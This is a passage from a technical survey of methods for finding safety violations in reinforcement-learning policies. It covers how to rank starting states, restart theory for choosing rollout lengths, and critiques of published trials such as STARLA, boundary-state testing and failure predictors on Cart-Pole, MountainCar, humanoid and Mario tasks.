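Sets of seeds with the same expected number of violations can differ in their chance of producing at least one. One seed with f = 1 and five seeds with f = 0.2 both give an expected number of 1, but the chance of at least one violation is 100 per cent for the single seed and 67 per cent for the five.

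Both quantities rise with every f(sᵢ), so choosing the N seeds with the highest f maximises both. The tester only needs to rank the seeds correctly to find them, so an error in the scores does harm only if it changes which seeds are in the top N.

A predictor trained on one version of a policy can help to test another. To explain why, Uesato and colleagues suppose that the risk of start x under version θ is a product, g(x) × h(θ), where g measures how hard the start is and h measures how prone the version is to failure. Early versions fail often, which provides plenty of data for learning g. The predictor may badly misjudge h for the final version, but that error multiplies every score by the same number, so it does not change the ranking. The argument doesn't hold if the final policy fails from quite different starts than earlier versions did.

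The formula for the chance of a find also assumes that the seeds' outcomes are independent, and the top of a ranking is where this is least likely. States a few steps apart in one recorded episode have almost the same score and, in a deterministic simulator, usually the same outcome. Suppose the tester picks 20 seeds and believes that each has a 20 per cent chance of failing:

| How the 20 seeds are related | Chance of at least one violation | Expected number of violating rollouts |
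|---|---|---|
| All independent | 98.8% | 4 |
| Four groups of five near-copies | 59% | 4 |
| All near-copies of one state | 20% | 4 |

The expected number is the same in every row, so a search that looks productive on average can still find nothing four times in five. When it succeeds, it finds the same fault 20 times. Requiring a minimum distance between seeds avoids much of this waste, but it sometimes means choosing a lower-scoring seed over a higher-scoring one.

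Lin and colleagues observed an extreme case of concentration with G-Model, which uses a generative neural network to propose tests. In MountainCar, 19 of its 20 searches found no failure in 100,000 tests each, while random testing needed about 2,200 tests on average to find one. This shows how badly a search can do when it keeps testing the wrong region, though it isn't a fair measure of G-Model at its best because the network's training had failed to converge.

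### The most that ranking can gain

If each random rollout fails with probability p, random testing needs 1/p rollouts on average to find a failure. Any search needs at least one, so a guided search can be at most 1/p times faster, measured in rollouts. For the BipedalWalker policy that Kang and colleagues tested, p is 1.6 per cent and the maximum speedup is about 62. For a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes, it is 110,000.

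A speed-up is therefore hard to judge without the base failure rate. A fifty-fold gain is close to perfect when p = 1.6 per cent, but with the same gain on the humanoid, the guided search would still need 2,200 rollouts.

The maximum gain over random testing is even smaller in a stochastic system. The optimal-seed proposition shows that even a tester who knows every risk needs 1/f* rollouts, so the gain cannot exceed f*/p. If the most dangerous start fails on one run in five and p is 1.6 per cent, no ranking can beat random testing by more than a factor of 12.5.

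Preparing the search can reduce the maximum gain further. If the tester has to use 50 extra rollouts to collect data for the critic, a perfect search finds its first violation on the 51st rollout, and the maximum gain at p = 1.6 per cent falls from 62 to about 1.2. Reusing data from the policy's training avoids these extra rollouts, which is one reason Uesato and colleagues did so.

The figure 1/p is an average, and individual searches vary widely around it. Lin and colleagues' data can be used to check this figure. They measured failure rates over 100,000 random tests and separately recorded how long random testing took to find its first failure, averaged over 20 searches.

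| Environment | Failures per 100,000 tests | Predicted tests to first failure (1/p) | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 442 | 491.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 610 | 532.8 |
| MountainCar | 56 | 1,786 | 2,177.1 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 893 | 1,261.3 |

With 20 searches, the standard error of each average is about 22 per cent of its value, and all four averages lie within two standard errors of the prediction. The humanoid average is still 41 per cent too high, which would inflate any speed-up calculated from it by the same proportion. Where a large random sample exists, 1/p is the better baseline. Comparing single searches is less reliable, because about one random search in 20 takes more than three times the average, so a guided method could appear to exceed the ceiling by luck.

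The ceiling holds when the speedup is counted in rollouts, but it can fail when the speedup is counted in steps. Suppose p is 1.6 per cent, the depth limit is 1,000 steps, and every fall happens at step 50. Random testing runs an average of 61.5 rollouts without a fall before the one that fails, or about 61,550 steps in total. A perfect guided search uses 50 steps, so it is more than 1,200 times faster. Most of that advantage comes from setting the depth limit far too high. With a limit of 50 steps, random testing would need only 3,125 steps on average, and the guided search would be 62.5 times faster.

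### How long each rollout should run

To find the best depth limit L, let T be the number of steps from a seed to a violation, with T infinite if no violation ever occurs. Let F(L) be the chance that T ≤ L, and let r be the number of steps of the budget that each simulator reset uses. Suppose each rollout starts from a new seed drawn from a group of similar seeds, so that T follows the same distribution each time.

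Call the expected total cost of reaching the first violation C. The first rollout costs r for the reset plus min(T, L) for the steps. With probability 1 − F(L) it finds nothing, and the tester is back where they began with the same expected cost ahead:

C = r + E[min(T, L)] + (1 − F(L)) × C,

which rearranges to

C = (r + E[min(T, L)]) / F(L).

*First Passage Under Restart* (Pal and Reuveni, 2016) derives the formula this way for resets that use none of the budget. *Restart could optimize the probability of success in a Bernoulli trial* (2017) adds the budget used by each start.

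The best rollout length L depends on the hazard, the chance of a violation on the next step given that none has happened yet. If the hazard is a constant h, the chance of surviving k steps is (1 − h)ᵏ, so F(L) = 1 − (1 − h)ᴸ, and summing the survival chances gives E[min(T, L)] = (1 − (1 − h)ᴸ)/h. With r = 0, the factor 1 − (1 − h)ᴸ cancels and C = 1/h for every L. A thousand rollouts of one step are then as good as one rollout of a thousand steps. *Mean-performance of sharp restart I* (Eliazar and Reuveni, 2020) proves for continuous time that C is the same for every L only when the hazard is constant.

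If each reset uses as much of the budget as r simulation steps, a constant hazard h favours long rollouts, because the expected budget needed to find a failure is C = 1/h + r/F(L), where F(L) is the probability of failure within L steps. With h = 0.01 and r = 10, C is about 155 steps at L = 20 and 112 at L = 200.

The hazard of most policies changes over time. A humanoid that starts off-balance either falls soon or recovers, so its hazard drops after the first moments. A car that slowly drifts out of its lane has almost no hazard at first and a high one later. The table gives the expected number of steps to a first violation when resets are free.

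| Depth limit, L | Constant hazard of 1% per step | 5% of seeds fail at step 10, the rest never | 5% of seeds fail at step 30, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 200 | no violation found |
| 20 | 100 | 390 | no violation found |
| 30 | 100 | 580 | 600 |
| 200 | 100 | 3,810 | 3,830 |

A limit that is one step too short can make the search fail completely, while one that is too long only wastes steps, roughly in proportion to its length. A tester who knows little about how violations develop should therefore risk setting the limit too long rather than too short.

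Eliazar and Reuveni also show that at the best finite limit on rollout length, the expected simulation time to find a violation equals one divided by the hazard at that limit. A rollout should therefore continue as long as its next step is more likely to produce a violation than an average step of the whole search. Including reset time in the formula does not change this condition, but it makes the best limit longer.

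### Splitting 1,000 steps

Take a budget of 1,000 steps with free resets. The tester can run 5 seeds for 200 steps each or 50 seeds for 20 steps each. Suppose that each seed independently has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a violation, always within 10 steps. The chance of at least one find is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent with 5 × 200, and

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92 per cent with 50 × 20.

The expected numbers of violations are 0.25 and 2.5. If the same 5 per cent of seeds need 30 steps to reach a violation, the 5 long rollouts still have a 23 per cent chance of finding one, but the 50 short rollouts have no chance. A compromise of 25 seeds for 40 steps each gives a 72 per cent chance in both cases, which makes it attractive to a tester who does not know which case applies.

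In practice, some violations come early and others late. The 50 short rollouts are more likely to find a violation if more than about a tenth of the dangerous seeds fail within 20 steps. This is because each short rollout uses a tenth as much of the budget as a long one, so it needs only about a tenth of the chance of success to be as good a use of the budget.

Two complications reduce the advantage of short rollouts. First, if each reset uses as much of the budget as 10 steps, the budget covers only 33 short rollouts, and their chance of finding an early violation falls from 92 to 82 per cent. The 5 long rollouts still fit if the last one stops at 150 steps, so their chance stays at 23 per cent. Second, running 50 seeds means including lower-ranked ones, whose individual risk may be well below 5 per cent. But the 50 seeds include the top 5, so if resets are free and violations occur early,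 the short split is always at least as likely as the long one to find a violation.

### What the theory of restarts adds

Computer scientists face the same problem with Las Vegas algorithms, randomised programs that always give a correct answer but take an unpredictable time to reach it. An unlucky run may go on for hours, so restarting can be quicker. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) proved that someone who knows the distribution of running times does best by restarting after the same fixed cutoff every time.

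*Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) explains the proof. When the distribution is already known, we learn nothing new from a failed run, so the problem is the same as before the run and the best cutoff is the same too. Varying the cutoff at random does not help either. Pal and Reuveni show that the expected total running time with a random cutoff is a weighted average of the expected times with fixed cutoffs, so it cannot be lower than the time with the best fixed cutoff.

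For a tester, "the program finishes" becomes "the policy violates the rule", and the cutoff becomes L. The result carries over only if each restart uses fresh randomness, which in a deterministic simulator means a new seed.

A tester rarely knows the distribution of T in advance. For this case, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman devised a schedule of run lengths that begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, then repeats the sequence and adds an 8, and so on. If the best fixed cutoff takes C steps on average, the schedule takes at most a constant multiple of C log C, and they proved that no schedule can guarantee a better rate. Ashur and Har-Peled give a simpler method with the same kind of guarantee, which draws the length t of each run at random with probability proportional to 1/t².

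Both schedules assume that resets are free, and both include many single-step runs, which are far too short to be useful for a humanoid. Multiplying every length by 10 gives seven rollouts of 10, 10, 20, 10, 10, 20 and 40 steps, for a total of 120. The multiplier should be at least the number of steps that could be simulated in the time one reset takes, or the search will spend most of its time resetting.

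The logarithmic factor in the guarantee also matters for small budgets. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) points out that it can make the schedule slower than never restarting, for example when the running time is always the same. Ashur and Har-Peled note that if violation times are spread evenly over an interval, the best cutoff is the end of the interval, which means never restarting. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) shows that even when restarts can help, as they always can for log-normal running times, a poorly chosen cutoff can be worse than none.

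A small pilot study is usually a better guide to when to cut off rollouts than a universal schedule. Starkov and Belan (2022), in *Universal performance bounds of restart*, prove a bound that covers processes that may never end. For testing, let q be the share of rollouts that would eventually violate the rule and m the median time those rollouts take to do so. Stopping every rollout after L = m steps catches half of these violations, so each rollout has probability F(L) = q/2 of finding one. The expected number of steps to find a violation is therefore at most 2m/q. With q = 5 per cent and m = 10, it is at most 400. If each reset takes as long as r steps, the bound becomes 2(m + r)/q. The pilot rollouts have to be long, because missing slow violations would make m look too small.

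Nikitin and Belan (2023), in *Constructing efficient strategies for the process optimization by restart*, show that a cutoff at the median time is certain to reduce the mean time if the median plus half the average reset time is less than half the original mean. This condition suits tasks in which every seed fails eventually but a few take extremely long. If some seeds never fail, the mean time is infinite, and any limit that catches some violations is better than no limit.

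If the simulator can save its state, the tester can also store a rollout at the depth limit instead of discarding it, and resume it later if the short rollouts find nothing. In the example of 50 rollouts of 20 steps, extending them all to 30 steps would take another 500 steps, while starting again would take 1,500. Ashur and Har-Peled describe such schemes and say that restarting from scratch can match them to within a constant factor. This limits the saving in theory, but a factor of two or three is still useful when simulation is slow.

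### Reserving part of the budget

Everything so far suggests concentrating on the highest-ranked seeds if the ranking is good, and a tester seldom knows that it is. One safeguard is to start a share α of the rollouts from random states. If ranked seeds fail at rate h and random ones at rate p, the average rollout fails at rate αp + (1 − α)h, and the expected number of rollouts is one divided by that. With p = 1.6 per cent:

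| Share of random rollouts | Expected rollouts if ranked seeds fail 20% of the time | Expected rollouts if ranked seeds never fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | no violation found |
| 10% | 5.5 | 625 |
| 20% | 6.1 | 313 |
| 50% | 9.3 | 125 |
| 100% | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Giving random testing 20 per cent of the rollouts adds about one rollout to the search if the ranking works. If the ranking is worthless, the ranked search alone would never succeed, while the mixed search takes five times as long as random testing. In general, if random testing gets a share α of the rollouts, the mixed search needs at most 1/(1 − α) times as many rollouts as the ranked search alone and at most 1/α times as many as random testing alone. With an even split, it needs at most twice as many as either. Uesato and colleagues recommend an even split for estimating failure rates, and the same arithmetic applies to finding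 a first failure. The random rollouts also provide a direct estimate of p.

A tester who starts random testing only after finishing the ranked list may run out of budget first, so it is safer to alternate between the two. This is less of a problem when the list is short. One method that Uesato and colleagues tried reruns the starts that caused failures during training, and for one humanoid policy none of these starts still produced a fall. They then switched to random testing, so the reruns used no more rollouts than there were starts on the list.

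Random rollouts are a poor safeguard when failures are very rare. If the failure probability p is 1/110,000, spending 20 per cent of a 10,000-rollout budget on 2,000 random rollouts gives less than a 2 per cent chance of finding a failure. For each of these rollouts, the tester could instead draw 100 random starts and run the one with the highest score. That could raise the hit rate by up to a hundredfold while still reaching starts that a stricter ranking would miss.

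Another option is to spread the reserved seeds evenly. Suppose the failing starts form a single block covering 1 per cent of a one-dimensional range. Tests spaced 1 per cent of the range apart must hit the block within 100 attempts. If the block's position is unknown, they take about 50 attempts on average, compared with 100 for random testing. This advantage almost disappears if the failing starts are scattered as isolated points.

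Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing, combines even spacing with a preference for difficult starts. It places each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one, working one dimension at a time. If tests already exist at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a range from 0 to 1, the next goes to 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, whereas 0.5, the midpoint of the widest gap, is only 0.2 from its neighbours. The rule favours the edges of the range, where tasks such as balancing a pole are hardest. For tasks that are hardest in the middle, the tester remaps the range so that the middle is tested first.

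In MountainCar, Lin and colleagues expected failures around a starting position of −0.5, but most were near −0.3. The wrong guess made the search less efficient, but it still found failures because the remaining tests covered the rest of the range. Spacing tests evenly protects much less against a wrong guess for the humanoid, because no practical number of tests can cover its 47-dimensional space of starting states.

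## Trials that start from states recorded inside episodes

A short rollout can reach a failure if it starts partway through an episode, but the tester must first find the dangerous moments. Researchers have looked for them with a learned risk critic, a search that records where it had to backtrack, and a classifier trained on failing episodes. There is little evidence that any of these beats random testing, because only the team that used the classifier compared its method with random testing.

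### The trial of the risk critic

Le and colleagues ran their algorithm on policies trained with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement-learning method. In Navigation2 and Maze, the policy steers towards a goal. In the insulin task, it picks one of 21 doses at each step. Each search method had 100 episodes per task.

The two competing methods each used part of the same guidance. Uncertainty-based search, from Dukkipati and colleagues, favoured states that the dataset covered poorly. DRLFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that keeps altering test inputs to provoke failures. Le and colleagues describe it as expanding states with high estimated risk, however well the dataset covered them.

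The new method recorded 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than either competitor. In insulin dosing, DRLFuzz recorded the most, with 100 violations in its 100 episodes.

Le and colleagues argue that DRLFuzz's dosing violations were less novel than the new method's. They measured novelty by the Mahalanobis distance, which is a point's distance from a dataset relative to the spread of the data. The average distance was 5.8 for DRLFuzz and over 49 for the new method, whose average rose to 534 when they allowed up to 20 mutations per step.

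Greater distance is better only if the states can occur. For normally distributed data in k dimensions, a typical point lies about √k from the centre, so a distance of 534 would be typical only in about 285,000 dimensions. The dosing violations at mutation depth 20 were therefore unlike anything in the dataset. They might represent rare and dangerous conditions, or glucose histories that no patient could have. Le and colleagues report no check to distinguish the two.

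Their measure of diversity, the average distance between pairs of violating trajectories, gave mixed results:

| Task | Le and colleagues' method | DRLFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin dosing | 71.54 | 34.96 |
| Navigation2 | 5.23 | 11.36 |
| Maze | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Uncertainty-based search scored 27.82 in dosing. Le and colleagues suggest that some randomness, like DRLFuzz's, helps find varied failures in simple tasks. The high score in dosing is not independent of the novelty result, because mutations that move states far from the dataset can also move them far from each other. The measure is also a poor guide to the number of faults. A hundred violations split evenly between two distant places would score well even if they came from only two faults.

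The new method found a violation in its first rollout in every task. DRLFuzz needed one or two rollouts, while uncertainty-based search needed six in Maze and two in the dosing runs with more mutations. DRLFuzz was the fastest overall, taking 2.5 seconds in Navigation2 and 22 seconds in dosing, whereas uncertainty-based search took up to 398 seconds. A tester who only wanted one violation quickly would have little reason to prefer the new method to DRLFuzz.

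### What a hit on the first rollout shows

A violation in the first rollout could mean that the ranking put a dangerous state at the top, or that the critic flags too readily, since the pseudocode counts its flags as violations. Suppose a good critic picks a top seed that actually fails 95 per cent of the time, and a useless critic flags 95 per cent of all states. Both would record a violation in the first rollout with 95 per cent probability, so a violation there doesn't favour either explanation.

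The high totals weaken this evidence further. About 94 of the 100 Maze rollouts recorded a violation, so with the same seeds in random order, the first rollout would still have had about a 94 per cent chance of recording one. The result is therefore not evidence that the ranking put the worst seeds first. The selected seeds may still be worse than the rest of the dataset, but testing that would require rollouts from the rest.

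The trial includes neither a random-seed baseline nor a version of the method with the ranking switched off. Without a base failure rate, readers can't tell how much room there was for improvement.

The main text does not specify whether the same critic judged the competing methods' rollouts. If it did, the count is biased towards methods that follow estimated risk. DRLFuzz's perfect score in dosing would then be unsurprising, and uncertainty-based search would look slow even if it caused as many real failures.

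Two more sets of runs would largely show whether the critic's ranking helps find real failures. The tester would start the policy from 100 top-ranked states and 100 random states in the dataset, without mutations, and count actual collisions or glucose readings outside the safe range. If the ranked states produced 90 failures and the random ones 5, starting from ranked states would find failures 18 times as often. If both groups produced 5, most of the critic's flags would be false alarms.

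### States where a search had to turn back

Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) found dangerous states without using learned risk scores in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*. They tested policies that play Super Mario Bros., a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level full of pits and enemies, and counted losing a life as a violation. Before testing a policy, they searched for any sequence of actions that completes the level.

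The search is depth-first. It takes one action after another until it reaches the goal or an unsafe state. From an unsafe state, it backs up to the most recent state with an untried action and continues from there. When it reaches the goal, the successful path, without the failed branches, becomes the reference trace. A boundary state is a state on this trace that the search returned to after a failed branch.

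In the paper's example, the search goes from the start, s₀, to s₁. The first action it tries there leads to s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅, and every route through them fails. The search returns to s₁, takes the other action, and reaches s₆ and then s₇. From s₇, one action leads only to failure through s₈ and s₉, and the other leads to the goal, s₁₀. The reference trace is s₀, s₁, s₆, s₇, s₁₀, and the boundary states are s₁ and s₇.

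The formal definition of a boundary state depends on bad states, from which every policy is certain to end in a violation. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action from it can lead to a bad state. Starting from boundary states solves a problem with risk critics, which give their highest scores to states where failure is already unavoidable. The rest of the reference trace shows that a violation can be avoided from the boundary state, although in a stochastic game it shows only that this happened once.

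In a stochastic environment, the search has to repeat each action to see its different outcomes. The chance of missing an outcome of probability p in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, so seeing it with confidence c takes

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

tries. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, that is 22. This calculation covers one outcome of one action. If ten such outcomes matter, the chance of seeing all of them is only about 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so the search can miss dangerous branches.

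The researchers test a policy by replaying the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then letting the policy play for up to 40 steps. The policy fails the test if it loses a life in that time. They run each test ten times, and they advise making the step limit much longer than the shortest path to the next unsafe state.

There are three sets of tests. The first starts at the boundary states. The second also starts tests a few steps before and after each one along the reference trace. The third goes back k steps from each boundary state and forces every possible sequence of k actions before the policy takes over. With five available actions and k = 2, that makes 25 tests per boundary state.

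Every agent tested committed violations in all three sets. After 80,000 episodes of training, the agent with the most actions to choose from failed about 38 per cent of the runs in the simplest set, while an agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed 10 per cent. The search that produced the reference trace used the same two moves, which may have favoured this second agent by testing it in situations it knew from training.

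For the agent with the most actions, tests that started near the boundary revealed failures at the third and fourth boundary states that starting exactly there had missed. Ten repetitions were not always enough to reveal a failure. In one experiment, the simplest set of tests recorded a failure at a boundary state, while a larger set that included the same test recorded none.

Across agents and stages of training, the correlation between reward and the frequency of failure was −0.7, so low reward was a fair but imperfect guide to danger. The researchers also kept the penalty for losing a life but made other rewards scarcer, expecting this to make agents more cautious. The change made safety worse in all but one comparison.

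The figures of 38 and 10 per cent are hit rates, not overall failure rates. We cannot conclude from them that boundary states speed up the search for failures without a comparison with starts drawn at random from the same path.

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, replace the yes-or-no boundary with a ranking. Let e(s, a) be the highest probability of staying safe after taking action a in state s, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. The importance of s is the largest difference between its actions:

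rank(s) = max over a, a′ of [ e(s, a) − e(s, a′) ].

If braking gives a 99 per cent chance of staying safe and accelerating gives a 40 per cent chance, the rank is 0.59. If a crash is certain whatever the policy does, every action scores 0, so the rank is also 0.

Pranger and colleagues check the policy's action in the highest-ranked states, hold those actions fixed in the model and recompute the ranking. If an action turns out to be unsafe, the states leading up to it rise in the ranking, so testing works backwards towards the original mistake. The method requires a model with the probability of every transition, which testers rarely have for a complex simulator.

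### Using the failures to repair the policy

In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) used failures at boundary states to decide where a policy needed more training. For each failure, they collected nearby examples of safe behaviour from a genetic search, which repeatedly altered and recombined successful paths and favoured those that earned high rewards or reached new states. They retrained the policy on a mixture of these examples and its own experience, then tested it again.

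They changed the tests by giving each action a 1 per cent chance of being random, which let the tests reach more states and showed how close the policy was to failing. They also set each test's length so that it ended before the next boundary state, which kept the tests independent of each other.

Repair did not always work at the first attempt. On the game's fourth level, the first round fixed most of the original failures but introduced others, so overall safety got worse. A second round fixed most of these, but one of the 16 tests still failed in three of five runs. Training the original policy for longer without repair, for the same total number of episodes, also made it less safe.

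On the third level, the policy failed almost none of the 31 tests after the first repair but still earned little reward. It was failing at a point that none of the tests covered. The team noticed this from the length of the episodes, added safe examples from that area and repaired the policy again. Rewards then rose, and test failures stayed rare.

They also repaired a policy for moving through three rooms containing lava. They report that the share of failures in 5,000 tests fell from 0.16 to 0.0062. The scale of their chart for the same experiment stops at 0.03, so 0.16 may be a misprint for 0.016. If so, the share fell by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 26.

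### Splicing episodes towards failure

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, which assembles likely failures from pieces of recorded episodes. They tried it on two small control tasks. In Cart-Pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and a violation occurs if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. A falling pole ends the episode but does not count as a violation. In their version of MountainCar, the violation is crossing the left edge of the track.

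STARLA first groups states that look alike to the policy. The tested policies compute an action value, Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s. Two states belong to the same group if

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for every action a,

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number and d sets the width of the groups. With d = 1, a state with action values of 12.3 and 11.8 shares a group with one at 12.9 and 11.2, because both round up to 13 and 12. Choosing d = 1 reduced about 250,000 recorded Cart-Pole states to 1,035 groups.

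Next, a classifier learns to use the groups of states an episode visits to predict whether the episode contains a violation. Zolfagharian and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained and tested it on 2,111 Cart-Pole episodes, including 733 failures, and 2,260 MountainCar episodes, including 456 failures. It correctly classified 97 per cent of the Cart-Pole episodes kept out of training and 99 per cent of those in MountainCar.

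The width of the groups strongly affects the classifier's accuracy. With d = 0.005, Cart-Pole had 195,073 groups and the classifier was right 63 per cent of the time, whereas always answering "safe" would have been right for 65 per cent of the episodes. With d = 100, there were only four groups and accuracy was 77 per cent.

Even the best scores do not show that the classifier can warn of a failure in advance. Its input includes the groups from the whole episode, up to the last states before the cart leaves the track, so it may be detecting a failure that has already happened. That is enough for STARLA, which uses the classifier to judge complete episodes that have not been run.

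The genetic search starts with a population of randomly started episodes. It favours episodes with low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, and small gaps between the policy's preference for its chosen action and for the next best. To create new candidates, it cuts one episode at some state, finds another that passes through the same group of states, and swaps everything after the cut. It occasionally changes one state slightly, for example by altering the cart's position or speed, and runs the policy from there.

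Splicing requires no simulation, so the budget counts only the episodes that STARLA actually runs. These are the ones with altered states and, at the end, the most promising candidates. Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing at equal numbers of episodes, once treating the starting population as free and once counting it:

| Task | Starting population | Episodes run | Failures with STARLA | Failures with random testing | Gain |
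|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole | counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| MountainCar | free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| MountainCar | counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

The differences are statistically significant, but failures were very common. Under random testing, the policies failed in about 33 per cent of Cart-Pole episodes and 13 per cent of MountainCar episodes, so random testing would find its first failure after about three rollouts in Cart-Pole and eight in MountainCar. Zolfagharian and colleagues explain that the standard rewards do little to discourage these violations, and they expect failures to be much rarer in real systems. The experiment therefore shows that STARLA collects more failures from weak policies, but not that it finds rare failures sooner.

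Counting only episodes also leaves out the time the search takes. STARLA ran for 65 minutes on average on MountainCar. On a different machine, Kang and colleagues ran about 627,000 random MountainCar tests in 12 hours, or about 57,000 every 65 minutes. At that speed and a failure rate of 13 per cent, random testing would find roughly 7,500 failures in the time STARLA took to find 466. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing may do better where simulation is fast. STARLA makes more sense when each episode is slow or needs physical hardware.

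### Checking that a spliced episode can happen

A spliced episode joins the start of one recording to the end of another, so the policy might never produce it. To check a candidate episode, Zolfagharian and colleagues start the simulator in the episode's first state and run the policy, comparing each action with the one in the candidate. If an action differs, they give the policy the candidate's state as input instead and compare again. They discard the candidate if the action still differs or if the run ends without a violation.

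The search produced an average of 5,313 candidates in Cart-Pole, of which this check confirmed at most about 45 per cent, and 2,809 in MountainCar, of which it confirmed at most about 17 per cent. Some candidates had qualified through low reward or an uncertain policy, so the classifier did not cause every false alarm. Still, counting predictions as violations, as Le and colleagues' pseudocode does, would have more than doubled the Cart-Pole total and multiplied the MountainCar total by six.

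The check also has a weakness, because replacing a state gives the policy a false observation. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this by saying that real sensors are noisy, that replacements were infrequent, and that the replacement states were similar to the originals. The cosine distance between the two states was below 0.25 in 94 per cent of cases in Cart-Pole and 99 per cent in MountainCar.

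A cosine distance limit of 0.25 is a loose standard because it allows an angle of up to 41 degrees between the two lists of numbers being compared. Cosine distance also ignores their size. For example, one cart may be 0.1 units from the centre and moving slowly, while another is 2 units away with a speed, pole angle and angular speed that are also 20 times greater. The cosine distance between them is 0, even though the first cart is safe and the second is about to leave the track.

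The replacements matter most when the simulator is deterministic. The standard versions of both tasks have no randomness after the first state, so a deterministic policy that starts where an old episode started will repeat that episode. Only a false observation could make it switch to another episode's ending. A stricter check would run the policy from the first state with no replacements and count a violation only if one still occurred.

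The confirmed failures can still help engineers. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to describe them, and the resulting rules had a median precision of over 96 per cent in both tasks. One rule describes a cart close to the right edge with the pole leaning heavily to the right. The policy can keep the pole up only by pushing right, which sends the cart off the track, so the mistake to repair probably happened earlier.

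### What each method needs to know

| Source of danger | What the tester needs | Does it depend on the tested policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk critic | Recorded steps with safety costs, including some violations | Yes |
| Search boundary | A simulator that can reset and step, a way to recognise the goal and unsafe states, and few enough actions to try them all | No |
| Episode classifier | Labelled episodes, including failures, and the policy's action values | Yes |

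Boundary states require no data about failures and can test many policies, so they suit a new policy with no recorded violations. But a mistake in these states would be dangerous whether or not the policy is likely to make one there, so a strong policy may pass every test and still fail elsewhere. A critic or classifier can learn a policy's particular weaknesses, but only those that resemble failures in its training data.

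Zolfagharian and colleagues say STARLA needs only the training data and no access to the policy's internals. But its grouping step uses the action values, which many policies do not compute and some suppliers would not share. The critic and the boundary search both work when only the policy's actions are available.

They also criticise boundary-state testing because a path that solves the task may be hard to find and may not pass near every danger, and because trying every action repeatedly takes many runs when there are many actions. These objections are sound, and the failure that the tests missed on the third Mario level is an example of a danger that the path did not pass near. Their claim that the method works only for policies that choose actions at random seems mistaken, since *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a fixed choice of action in each state.

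### Later tests on stronger policies

More recent tests have used policies that fail much less often, and guidance has not reliably helped. On the Cart-Pole policy that Lin and colleagues tested, random testing needed about 490 tests on average to find a failure, while their own method, Prior Random Testing, needed about 63. Two fuzzers, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, each needed more than 2,000. When Kang and colleagues gave six methods 12 hours each, random testing found more failures than every method except MDPFuzz in both MountainCar and BipedalWalker.

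Neither team ran STARLA or used boundary states, but their results suggest that it would be hard to collect enough training data for STARLA. Its starting population of 1,500 random episodes would contain only three or four failures at the 0.226 per cent failure rate of Lin and colleagues' policy, whereas the original Cart-Pole classifier had 733. The tester could add failures from early in the policy's training, but the finished policy may no longer make those mistakes.

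## Trials that choose new starting configurations

A policy's early failures can still guide testing if they show what makes a starting configuration difficult. Uesato and colleagues used early failures to train a failure predictor, a model that estimates the chance of failure from a starting configuration before the tester runs it. Several later methods build on this idea, and their trials provide much of the evidence that ranking configurations by predicted risk can find violations sooner than random testing.

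### Learning from weaker versions of a policy

A finished policy may fail too rarely to provide enough training data for a predictor. The median humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting 100 falls would have taken about 11 million episodes, while training the policy took fewer than 300,000. Earlier versions of the policy fell much more often, and those falls had already been recorded.

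In one of the two tasks, the policy drives a simulated racing car. The starting configuration is the shape of the track, and the policy fails if the car hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid has to stay standing from a given pose, and the policy fails if the humanoid's head drops below 0.7 metres. For each recorded episode, the predictor receives the starting configuration, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the policy's actions contained, and it learns to predict whether the episode ended in failure. The team discarded data from the beginning of training, when the policy failed very often.

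Because humanoid failures were so scarce, the predictor for that task compares each new pose with the 32 most similar recorded ones. It gives closer poses more weight and estimates the chance of failure as

(b + total weight of the poses that failed) / (2b + total weight of all 32),

where b is a learned constant. If no recorded pose is close, the weights are near 0 and the estimate is about 0.5. That is far above the real failure rate, so unfamiliar poses rise towards the top of the ranking and the search tries some of them.

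The tester then runs the highest-scoring start from each random pool until the policy fails. The table shows the expected number of episodes to a first failure, given as the median for five policies with the range in brackets.

| Task | Failure predictor | Random testing | Replaying training failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | same as random testing |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |

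The gains are large even after counting the time spent training the predictor. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to make the median humanoid fall, compared with 6 minutes of guided search after 70 minutes of training, which is about 61 times as fast overall. For driving, random testing took 2.7 hours, compared with about 1 minute of search after 5 minutes of training. The team made the humanoid test harder by choosing the most reliable version of each policy, which was often not the last one.

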